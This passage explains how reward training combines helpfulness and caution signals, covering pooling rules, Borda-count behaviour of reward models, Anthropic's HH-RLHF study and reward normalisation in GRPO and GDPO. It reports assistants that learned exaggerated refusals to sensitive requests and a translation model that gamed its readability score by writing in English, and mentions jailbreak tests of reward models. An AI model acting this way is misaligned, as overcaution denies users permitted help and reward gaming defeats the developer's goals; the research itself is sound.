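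Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is the only externally Bayesian formula. A key condition, as Koliander and colleagues state it, is that the pooled value of an outcome may depend only on the values the experts give that outcome, apart from the final rescaling. Without this condition, other externally Bayesian rules exist, but they have no simple form. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, also support logarithmic pooling by comparing it with the fully Bayesian response to disagreement, which treats other people's opinions as evidence. Logarithmic pooling sometimes gives the same answer as that response, while under standard assumptions linear pooling can match it only in trivial cases.

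A chatbot developer can benefit even without the Bayesian motive. Deleting the full answers from a mixed dataset cut the helpfulness teacher's weight from 50% to 23%. If the developer averages rewards instead, forbidding A doesn't change the weights.

The logarithmic pool also answers two dose questions independently if each teacher does. It then gives two full answers in about 5% of conversations (0.23 × 0.23), compared with 25% for the linear pool over whole conversations. Koliander and colleagues note that the logarithmic pool is guaranteed to preserve this kind of factorisation, but not every independence on which the teachers might agree.

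### Every scoring rule has its own pool

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the choice of pool to how a forecaster is paid. If a forecaster reports probabilities p and outcome j happens, a scoring rule pays them s(p; j). The rule is proper if an honest report gives the highest expected payment. The logarithmic rule pays log p(j), and the quadratic rule penalises the squared distance between the report and the outcome.

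Each proper rule has an expected payment G(p) for an honest forecaster, and G has a gradient g, the list of its rates of change with respect to each probability. The matching pool p* is the one whose gradient is the weighted average of the experts' gradients:

g(p*) = Σ wₖ g(pₖ).

For the quadratic rule, g is twice the probabilities, so p* is the linear pool. For the logarithmic rule, g is log p plus a constant, so p* is the logarithmic pool. With more than two outcomes, this equation may have no solution for some scoring rules. In that case, Neyman and Roughgarden take the forecast that minimizes the weighted sum of the rule's associated divergence from the experts.

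They justify the match with a subcontracting example. Suppose the two rows are two experts' forecasts of three outcomes. A middleman is paid by the logarithmic rule for a single forecast and pays each expert half of what that rule awards them. Reporting the logarithmic pool earns the middleman a profit of 0.66 whichever outcome occurs, equal to −log Z above. Reporting the linear pool earns 1.11 if A or C happens and nothing if B does. In general, the matching pool is the only report that maximizes the middleman's worst-case profit.

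The same equation explains why averaging rewards multiplies policies. A learner that maximises its average reward minus β·G(p) settles where the reward equals β·g(p) plus a constant, so averaging the rewards averages the gradients. With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty is the logarithmic rule's G, up to a constant. If the developer penalised the sum of squared probabilities instead, the same averaged rewards would lead to the linear pool, as long as no probability reached zero. Shi and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for a family of penalties. The pool that reward training produces therefore depends partly on a penalty that developers adopted for other reasons.

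Unlike a forecast, a policy has no eventual outcome to be scored against, so a developer doesn't have to prefer one scoring rule. But the choice matters for small probabilities because, as Neyman and Roughgarden point out, the logarithmic rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while the quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same.

### Near-vetoes

Suppose the caution teacher lowers A's probability from 0.02 to 0.0001 and moves the difference to refusal. A's share drops from 0.36 to 0.35 under the linear pool, but from 0.23 to 0.02 under the logarithmic pool. Moving about 2% of one teacher's probability nearly removes A as an option for the learner. If the caution teacher gives A a probability of exactly zero, the veto is complete, whatever probability the other teacher gives A and however small the caution teacher's weight. If every answer gets a zero from at least one teacher,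 Z is zero and the pool is undefined.

A veto may be the right way to enforce caution on some requests, but helpfulness teachers have one too. A helpfulness teacher that almost never refuses can push refusals down to 2% by the same arithmetic, even on prompts where refusing is right.

The pool is most sensitive to very small probabilities, which are also the hardest to measure. In a thousand written answers, a teacher with a probability of 0.02 for A would produce about twenty full answers. A teacher with a probability of 0.0001 would most likely produce none, and so would one with 0.00001, yet these two would affect the pool quite differently. Comparisons have the same problem. If a teacher never picks A over C, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so the final gap depends on when training stops as much as on the teacher. Teachers can also gain influence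 by exaggerating. A caution teacher who knows the rule can drive A as low as it likes by reporting an extreme aversion, while under the linear pool it can at most remove its own 0.01.

### How the answers are grouped

Suppose the developer only wants to know how often the learner will give some answer instead of refusing. Adding the pooled probabilities of A and B gives 0.77. The developer could instead merge A and B into a single event, "some answer", before pooling. The helpfulness teacher gives that event 0.98 and the caution teacher gives it 0.30, and pooling it against refusal gives 0.82. The two figures can differ because logarithmic pooling lacks the eventwise independence that singles out linear pooling. Here they differ because the teachers disagree about how to divide "some answer" between A and B. That disagreement lowers the total when A and B are pooled separately, but has no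 effect when they are merged first.

This is a practical problem for language models, since the real list of answers contains every possible wording. Suppose both teachers still give B 28% of the time, but the helpfulness teacher writes nine out of ten of these answers as bullet points and the caution teacher writes nine out of ten as prose. Pooling the two formats separately cuts B's total share from 0.54 to 0.42. The compromise answer loses nearly a quarter of its probability because of formatting, even though both teachers give it equally often. If both used the same mix of formats, splitting B by format would not change its share.

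Generating text one token at a time also regroups the answers. Suppose the first word determines whether the learner answers or refuses (C), and later words determine whether the answer is A or B. A learner that samples from the multiplied probabilities at each step answers with probability 0.82 and, if it answers, chooses B with probability 0.70. It gives A, B and C 24%, 58% and 18% of the time, so it refuses less often than it would if it sampled from the pool over whole answers. For this reason, methods like that of Shi and colleagues are approximate even when every separate model is perfectly trained.

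### Weights that sum to more than one

A developer who adds the two scores instead of averaging them gives each teacher a weight of one. The products are then 0.014, 0.078 and 0.014, and B's share rises from 0.54 to 0.74. With an even reference policy, adding the scores has the same effect as averaging them and halving β.

With any other reference policy there is a correction. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) works out the best policy for a sum of rewards with arbitrary weights. If the weights sum to s, it is

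π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − s) · Π πₖ(y)^wₖ.

When two teachers each have a weight of one, the formula divides by the reference policy once, because each teacher's policy already contains it and multiplying them counts it twice. The same formula with every weight at one is called multiplicative pooling when experts combine their beliefs about a fact. Their shared starting belief then takes the place of the reference policy. Koliander and colleagues show that this rule is correct when each expert has independent evidence.

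For the two reviewers with independent clues who each put the chance of harm at 80%, multiplying gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, which is correct. The logarithmic pool with weights of one half stays at 80%, as the linear pool did. Roche (2019) explains in *Composite Bayesian inference* that weights summing to one treat the sources as fully redundant and so tend to produce underconfidence, while giving every source a weight of one treats them as independent and risks counting the same evidence twice. Roche recommends learning the weights from data where possible, because good weights usually lie between these extremes.

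Another advantage of multiplying is that the order in which someone hears opinions doesn't affect the result. Suppose a person starts at 50% and averages their probability with each colleague's in turn. They end at 42.5% if they meet a colleague at 80% and then one at 20%, but at 57.5% if they meet them in the opposite order. Multiplying gives 50% either way. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) uses this property to defend multiplicative pooling, which it calls "upco", for people who take on others' opinions about some piece of evidence and then adjust their remaining beliefs to fit.

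None of this determines what the total weight should be when the teachers disagree about values, because two people who both dislike answer A haven't supplied two independent clues. The total only controls how strongly the learner concentrates on its most probable answer. But it does matter how the weights are set when a teacher is added. Suppose a second caution teacher joins whose row is identical to the first. If every teacher has a weight of one, A falls to 1% and C rises to 31%, although the new teacher adds no new view. If the two caution teachers split the old weight between them, the probabilities stay the same.

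### Whether the teachers gain from pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member of a pool is better off inside it. Their members are parts of a neural network, each modelled as a probability distribution over outcomes, but the mathematics applies equally to the teachers' rows. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it. The member gains if its average welfare is higher under the pool P than under its own distribution Pₖ:

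Δₖ = Σ P(y) log Pₖ(y) − Σ Pₖ(y) log Pₖ(y) = H(Pₖ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pₖ).

H is the entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is large when a distribution is spread out. A member therefore gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the member's by more than the distance between the two distributions.

When the members' distributions differ, linear pooling always leaves at least one member worse off. The averaged distribution has more entropy than the members' distributions have on average, which makes the weighted sum of the Δₖ negative. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one member at random and letting it decide.

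With two members and only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. Let xₖ be the probability that member k gives the first outcome, and x the pooled probability, which lies between x₁ and x₂. The gain simplifies to

Δₖ = (x − xₖ) · log( xₖ / (1 − xₖ) ).

If both members favour the same outcome, the pool gives it a lower probability than the member who favoured it more strongly did, so that member is worse off. If they favour different outcomes, both are worse off.

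With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every teacher. In the paper's construction, the teachers share a favourite outcome, and each has a different second choice that the others almost rule out. For example, one teacher could give outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01, while another gives them 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Their logarithmic pool gives B a probability of 90%, and each teacher gains about 0.03 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Under the linear pool, each loses 0.28 nats. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no set of positive weights lets every teacher gain.

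The two painkiller teachers are such a group. Each loses 0.98 nats under the logarithmic pool and 1.21 under the linear one. No policy could leave both as well off as their own rows do, because B is the best answer for their combined welfare, and each would still lose 0.59 if the learner always gave B.

How much these losses matter depends on what log probability measures. Lee and colleagues choose it because networks train on log probability, which is a better reason to use it for parts of a network than for people. In the example, it matches the teachers' Bradley–Terry scores up to a constant, so it at least reflects their choices. Like those scores, though, it makes a teacher who wavers look less invested than one who is consistent.

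The baseline is also debatable. Each teacher's loss is measured against having its own policy deployed, which can't happen for both teachers. If a coin toss decided whose policy the learner copies, each teacher would lose 1.21 nats on average, and the logarithmic pool is 0.23 nats better than that for both. The gains in the favourable case also come entirely from reduced randomness. A learner that nearly always gives B serves a teacher well if the 20% that the teacher gives to A is hesitation. But the teacher may have meant one user in five to get the full figures, perhaps because some of them are nurses. In that case the learner has removed something the teacher wanted, and the change still counts as a gain under the log score.

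## Training one reward model on both groups' comparisons

Averaging two sets of scores requires two reward models. A simpler method is to combine both groups' comparisons and train a single reward model on them, without recording who made which choice. The model then has to fit both groups' opinions with one score per answer.

For any pair of answers i and j, the file shows an average of the groups' choices. If a fraction w of the comparisons comes from helpfulness teachers, i wins with frequency

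P(i, j) = w·P_H(i, j) + (1 − w)·P_C(i, j),

where P_H and P_C are the two groups' probabilities of choosing i over j. This is linear pooling applied to choices between answers instead of to the answers themselves. For the painkiller question with equal weights, the averages are as follows.

| | Helpfulness teacher | Caution teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses B over A | 29% | 93% | 61% |
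| Chooses B over C | 93% | 29% | 61% |
| Chooses A over C | 97% | 3% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these averages put B 0.45 above A and C. That is about half the 0.86 lead B gets from averaging the two teachers' scores. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the learner gives B 44% of the time and A and C 28% each. B's share is higher than under the linear pool (28%) and lower than under the logarithmic pool (54%).

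Averaging choices also limits how much a strong preference can count. When the caution teacher lowered A's probability from 0.02 to 0.0001, A's share of the logarithmic pool fell from 0.23 to 0.02. With averaged choices, A's share falls only from 0.28 to 0.26, because the caution teacher already hardly ever chose A, so the averages barely change. *The Sign Estimator* describes this as a general fault of the standard method, which can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

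### The ranking is a Borda count

At the best-fitting scores, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins in the file. If the file compares i with j nᵢⱼ times, then for every answer i

Σ nᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ nᵢⱼ P(i, j),

where both sums run over the other answers j. Suppose every pair appears equally often, so that the nᵢⱼ cancel. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides, for i against itself, turns the left side into a sum of σ(rᵢ − rₖ) over all answers k. This sum is the same function of rᵢ for every answer, and it increases with rᵢ. The answer with the higher score is therefore always the one with the higher average win rate.

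In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for any dataset that mixes judgments made for unrecorded reasons, which they call hidden context. They show that the ranking matches the one given by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The ranking matters most when β is small.

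In the painkiller example, B's win rates against A and C add up to 1.22 whatever the weights. A overtakes B when helpfulness teachers supply more than 71% of the comparisons, and C overtakes B when caution teachers do. Each group is weighted by the number of comparisons it supplies, not the number of people in it, so a group that labels twice as fast counts twice as much.

An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose, for simplicity, that teachers always choose the answer they prefer. Helpfulness teachers, who prefer A to B, make 60% of the comparisons, and caution teachers, who prefer B to A, make the other 40%. With only these two answers, A scores higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

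Adding another answer, D, can reverse the ranking of A and B. D is a poorer version of B that warns about overdose but leaves out how to reach a poison centre. Everyone prefers B to D, and caution teachers prefer D to A. If the file compares all three pairs equally often, A's win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B's to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. B now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and D is nobody's first choice. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for D. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the file it does so only 40% of the time.

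The result also depends on which pairs the teachers compare. If nobody compares B with D, A again leads both by 0.41. So the only comparison on which everyone agrees determines whether A or B ranks higher. This gives teachers a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this known weakness of the Borda count. If the helpfulness teachers claimed to prefer D to B, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win.

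The count also misses how much is at stake for each person, because a comparison records only which answer they prefer. In an example invented by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when the hidden differences between people affect every answer alike, but helpfulness and caution teachers differ most over particular kinds of answer.

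Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the learner directly on comparisons without a reward model, has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the resulting policy also follows the Borda count.

### When the ranking respects majorities

In the example with D, 60% of teachers prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to D. Voting theorists call an answer that beats each of the others head-to-head a Condorcet winner, and many think a voting rule should elect it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to elect it.

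Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work so well in practice if they fail such a basic test. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.) They attribute this to most datasets having at most one label for each pair of answers. One answer in each labeled pair then gets all the votes, so an answer that has beaten every other has the most wins possible and receives the highest score. If several people label a pair, the developer can get the same guarantee by replacing their votes with the majority's choice. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories. In the example, A would have two victories, B one and D none.

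The guarantee for single labels applies to the majority in the dataset, which may differ from the majority of teachers. If one randomly chosen teacher labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its 40% of the time, and the three answers beat each other in a circle the remaining 24%. A reward model also generalizes across similar prompts. Across thousands of questions like this one, with each pair labelled once, A would beat B about 60% of the time and B would always beat D. To the extent that the model treats those questions alike, it again fits averages and ranks the answers by Borda count.

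Whether the majority should win a dispute about values is also debatable. Under majority relabelling, a group with 51% of the votes on a pair determines its label just as a group with 99% would. Caution teachers with 40% of the votes would lose every dispute with a united helpfulness group. Xiao and colleagues themselves propose a further condition, group preference matching, meant to ensure fairness between subgroups, and show that standard training does not meet it.

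### Anthropic's experiment in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's large-scale attempt to train one reward model on two groups' comparisons. Crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with whatever they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the red-teaming task chose the more harmful reply, and the reward model learned to prefer the other one.

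Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It checked the quality of their writing but not their choices, and later found that the workers agreed with its own researchers only about 63% of the time. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

During data collection, workers first talked to an early model, then mainly to one that wrote several replies and used a reward model to pick the best, and finally to models that Anthropic retrained about once a week.

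| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Helpfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 51% |
| Best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Weekly retraining | 22,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 73% |

The weights therefore depended on what the workers collected at each stage. If both groups had judged the painkiller question in the final proportions, helpfulness would have had just enough weight to rank the full answer first.

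The groups judged different conversations, though, which changed the outcome. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each training set had 42,000 comparisons, and the mixture ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on one value alone did far worse than chance on comparisons about the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have got about half of the harmlessness comparisons right, so the helpfulness models must have systematically preferred the replies that the harmlessness group labelled as worse.

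Models trained on a mixture could do well on both values. In the larger models, average accuracy rose steeply when a small share of comparisons for the second value was added, then stayed nearly flat as that share grew. Weighting each harmlessness comparison ten times as heavily as before lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models would be better at this, so the proportions of the mixture would affect them less.

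Mixing the comparisons made the models slightly underconfident, whereas models trained on helpfulness alone predicted the workers' choices with about the right confidence. A model that fitted the averaged choices exactly would be calibrated, so the underconfidence suggests that a single score per reply didn't fully fit the mixture. Underconfident scores are also closer together, which weakens the signal for reinforcement learning.

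A more serious problem appeared at the next step. Early in the project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the data, while their helpfulness scores could still improve. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Red-teamers also chose the worse reply each time, so their conversations moved in a harmful direction and rarely included excellent replies to bad requests. The researchers had in mind replies that explain the problem and try to talk the user out of the request.

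The KL penalty did little to restrain this because its coefficient was only 0.001. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The mix of prompts therefore also weights the values against each other, separately from the mix of comparisons used to train the reward model. The researchers also recommended that others collect harmlessness data in which workers mostly choose the better reply.

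### Where sorting the prompts fails

Anthropic released the comparisons as a public dataset called HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that its two parts have almost no subject matter in common. The helpfulness part has a lot about cooking and history, while the harmlessness part leans towards crime and slurs. This makes the conversations easy to sort, but a model may sort them by the wrong features. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, appear more often in the harmlessness part. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the dataset, they found exaggerated caution that varied between demographic groups.

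They also read about 4,200 of the replies that had been marked as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were what the dataset's makers had wanted, which was a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the user. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore learns caution from teachers who often rewarded incompetence and often had no good answer to choose.

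Sorting also fails when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models, one on each half of HH-RLHF and one on both halves. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. Each test paired a safe reply with a harmful one.

| Trained on | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with workers on helpfulness |
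|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On ordinary requests, the combined model keeps most of the helpfulness model's accuracy. On jailbreaks, its accuracy is close to halfway between those of the two specialists, as one would expect if it could not identify which standard applied. The same could happen with the painkiller question.

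### Conflict inside small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked inside the networks for signs of the conflict. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes each of two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained each size on helpfulness data, harmlessness data and both, with three runs of every combination. They tested the models on tasks from other benchmarks.

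Their main measure, retention, is the share of test items the mixed model judged correctly, out of those that at least one of the two specialist models judged correctly. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was higher for simple skills, at 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. It was only about 0.25 on several tasks that pair a sound answer with one that looks helpful but misses the point.

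Part of that last loss may be less serious than it appears. The harmlessness specialists did much better than the helpfulness specialists on the trick tasks, scoring 65% against 23% on one of them. But on easy ordinary instructions they were right only 18% of the time, far below chance. A model that simply gave low scores to helpful-looking answers would produce both results. It therefore isn't clear that the mixed model lost a skill by not retaining this tendency, although its 22% on the same trick task is still poor.

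The mixed models could also partly distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. On XSTest, the harmlessness specialists correctly preferred a refusal for unsafe prompts 99% of the time, but an answer for safe prompts only 6% of the time. The helpfulness specialists scored 12% and 91%. The mixed models scored 86% and 64%, higher than the specialists' averages of 55% and 49%.

To locate the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons (single units of a network) that were most active on each value's data. Nearly half of the neurons identified for either value were identified for both, compared with 30% for a random selection matched layer by layer. These shared neurons were under 5% of the total. Switching them off in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons identified for only one value lowered accuracy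 by at most about 1 point.

In the specialist models, helpfulness and harmlessness worked against each other. Switching off the harmlessness models' most active neurons lowered performance on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved it on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the helpfulness models lowered performance on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

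The shared neurons might still have carried information useful for both values, such as a general sense of what the user wants. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored the result on a scale from +1, where both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, to −1, where they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which is good evidence that the values compete for the same units. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much.

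The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the largest in the 2022 study, so the results can't overturn that study's finding that size reduces the conflict. The SmolLM2 family supports the finding. Its mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 shows no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest, so size alone isn't enough to reduce the conflict.

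The new results limit what can be concluded from the old finding. The 2022 tests on mixtures used held-out comparisons from the same collection, where the two kinds of conversation are easy to tell apart. Even the largest SmolLM2 model, which almost closed the gap on such comparisons, kept only about a third of the specialists' correct judgments on some trick tasks from outside the collection. A larger model should sort prompts better, but neither study shows that size resolves disagreements between the groups about the same prompt.

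### Finding the hidden groups

If a file of comparisons between two answers doesn't record which group made each choice, it can be impossible to recover the groups from the pattern of choices, however large the file is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* with a simple case. Half of the teachers have exactly the opposite scores to the other half, so every pair of answers splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

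Asking teachers to pick the best of three answers can distinguish groups that disagree from teachers who are indifferent. Suppose one group scores A, B and C at 3, 0 and −3, and an equally large group scores them at −3, 0 and 3. Their combined choices split evenly on every pair. But when they choose among all three, the first group picks A about 95% of the time and the second picks C about 95% of the time. The combined choices are about 48% for A, 5% for B and 48% for C, while indifferent teachers would choose each a third of the time.

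Chidambaram and colleagues build on a result from economics to show that choices among three or more answers are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, even if each teacher makes only one choice. The proof assumes an unlimited number of teachers, scores that are weighted sums of known features, and answers that vary enough in those features. It also assumes that the prompts and answers a teacher sees don't depend on the teacher's type. Anthropic's collection broke this last condition by design, since red-teamers wrote their own prompts.

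In practice, the gain so far is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated teachers with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each teacher make one choice. Their method alternates between guessing each teacher's group and training a model for each group. When teachers chose between two answers, the resulting models correctly predicted the opposed groups' preferences 52% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. When teachers chose among three, the models reached 58% for both groups. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%.

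Teachers may split on a two-way choice because they hold lasting and opposed views, or because they had to choose between answers that seemed equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way labels can't separate these explanations, and that a better statistical method wouldn't help. Anthropic removed the weakest preferences, which would have filtered out some forced choices. Asking the same person twice would help more, because someone with a firm view should give the same answer again.

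Developers can also record who made each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues show that two-way comparisons do identify an individual teacher's preferences if that teacher makes enough of them on varied answers, though the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model. If a developer has briefed one group on helpfulness and another on caution, it is much easier to label each comparison with its group. Each group can then have its own reward model.

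## Adding two separate reward scores

With a reward model for each value, the developer can score every answer twice and train the learner on a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w · r_H(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_S(x, y),

where r_H is the helpfulness score, r_S is the safety score and w is between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty, this leads to the logarithmic pool of the policies that the two scores would produce separately. The rule looks transparent, because w seems to state how much helpfulness counts. But w has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of the two scores.

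### Stated weights and effective weights

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. This constant is harmless when two scores are added, because it shifts the total for every answer to a prompt by the same amount. The scale causes trouble, because it can differ between the two groups of teachers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula measures gaps between scores in units of the noise in the teachers' choices.

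Suppose that, across the answers a learner typically gives, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then at w = 0.5 an answer that is one standard deviation safer gains 1.5 points, while one that is one standard deviation more helpful gains 0.25, a sixth as much. The developer would have to set w to about 0.86 to make the two gains equal.

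Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the consequences for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the learner writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (total score − group's mean total) / (standard deviation of the group's totals).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the two scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of their sum. For scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score has little effect on what the model learns.

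Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. Training a version of Llama 3.2 on the plain sum of the two scores raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. An AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when the researchers rescaled each score before adding.

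### Normalising each score first

The usual remedy is to subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding the two scores. A developer can calculate the mean and standard deviation once from a large set of answers, or recalculate them for each prompt from the answers GRPO has just sampled.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. The method, developed at Nvidia, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across all the prompts in a training batch. The paper's main argument is that this preserves distinctions that the first route loses. Suppose the learner writes two answers, and each can earn two pass-or-fail rewards. Before GDPO's batch step, the advantages are as follows.

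| Rewards earned by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO gives the same signal whether the better answer scores higher on one reward or both, while GDPO gives a signal twice as strong when that answer scores higher on both.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem also occurs with continuous scores. If the other answers in the group stay the same, GRPO treats an answer scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety the same as one scoring 0.5 for each. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since a plain sum already implies that the two answers are equally good. In the table, GRPO always favours the right answer, and only the size of the update is in question.

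Normalising each reward separately doesn't resolve a perfect conflict either. Liu and colleagues describe three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO would distinguish between the answers, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out.

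In experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. A small model's accuracy at calling software tools was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% instead of 76.3%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a model rewarded for correct and short answers got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and the share of its answers over the length limit was 6.5% instead of 10.8%.

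Even with normalised rewards, however, the weights did not reliably control behaviour. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in a larger model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by only about 1 percentage point. The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They suggest that the length limit is much easier to satisfy than correctness, so the model learns to meet it almost regardless of its weight. The same problem may arise with a caution score, because refusing is easy to learn.

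Other groups have had less success with GDPO. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain sum and with a version that normalises each reward but leaves out the batch step. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task and model | Before training | Plain sum | Each reward normalised | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 25.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% |
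| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.1% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 58.4% | 44.3% | 60.1% |

On mathematics, the GDPO models kept nearly all their answers within the length limit but became less accurate than before training. Normalising each reward without the batch step did about as well as the plain sum there, so the batch step may have caused the drop in accuracy. But Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the batch step. On coding, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that GDPO scored about the same as the plain sum at three model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the fourth. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement-learning runs, reports that four variants of per-reward normalisation all failed, and attributes this to a diluted correctness signal.

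Jiang and colleagues' method beat GDPO on accuracy in all four tests. It normalises each reward and then multiplies its weight by the reward's standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation and leaves the plain weighted sum with a different divisor. Hu and colleagues also change only the divisor of the plain sum, and their method also beat GDPO's average at every size. Part of the benefit researchers seek from rebalancing rewards may therefore come from controlling the size of the updates.

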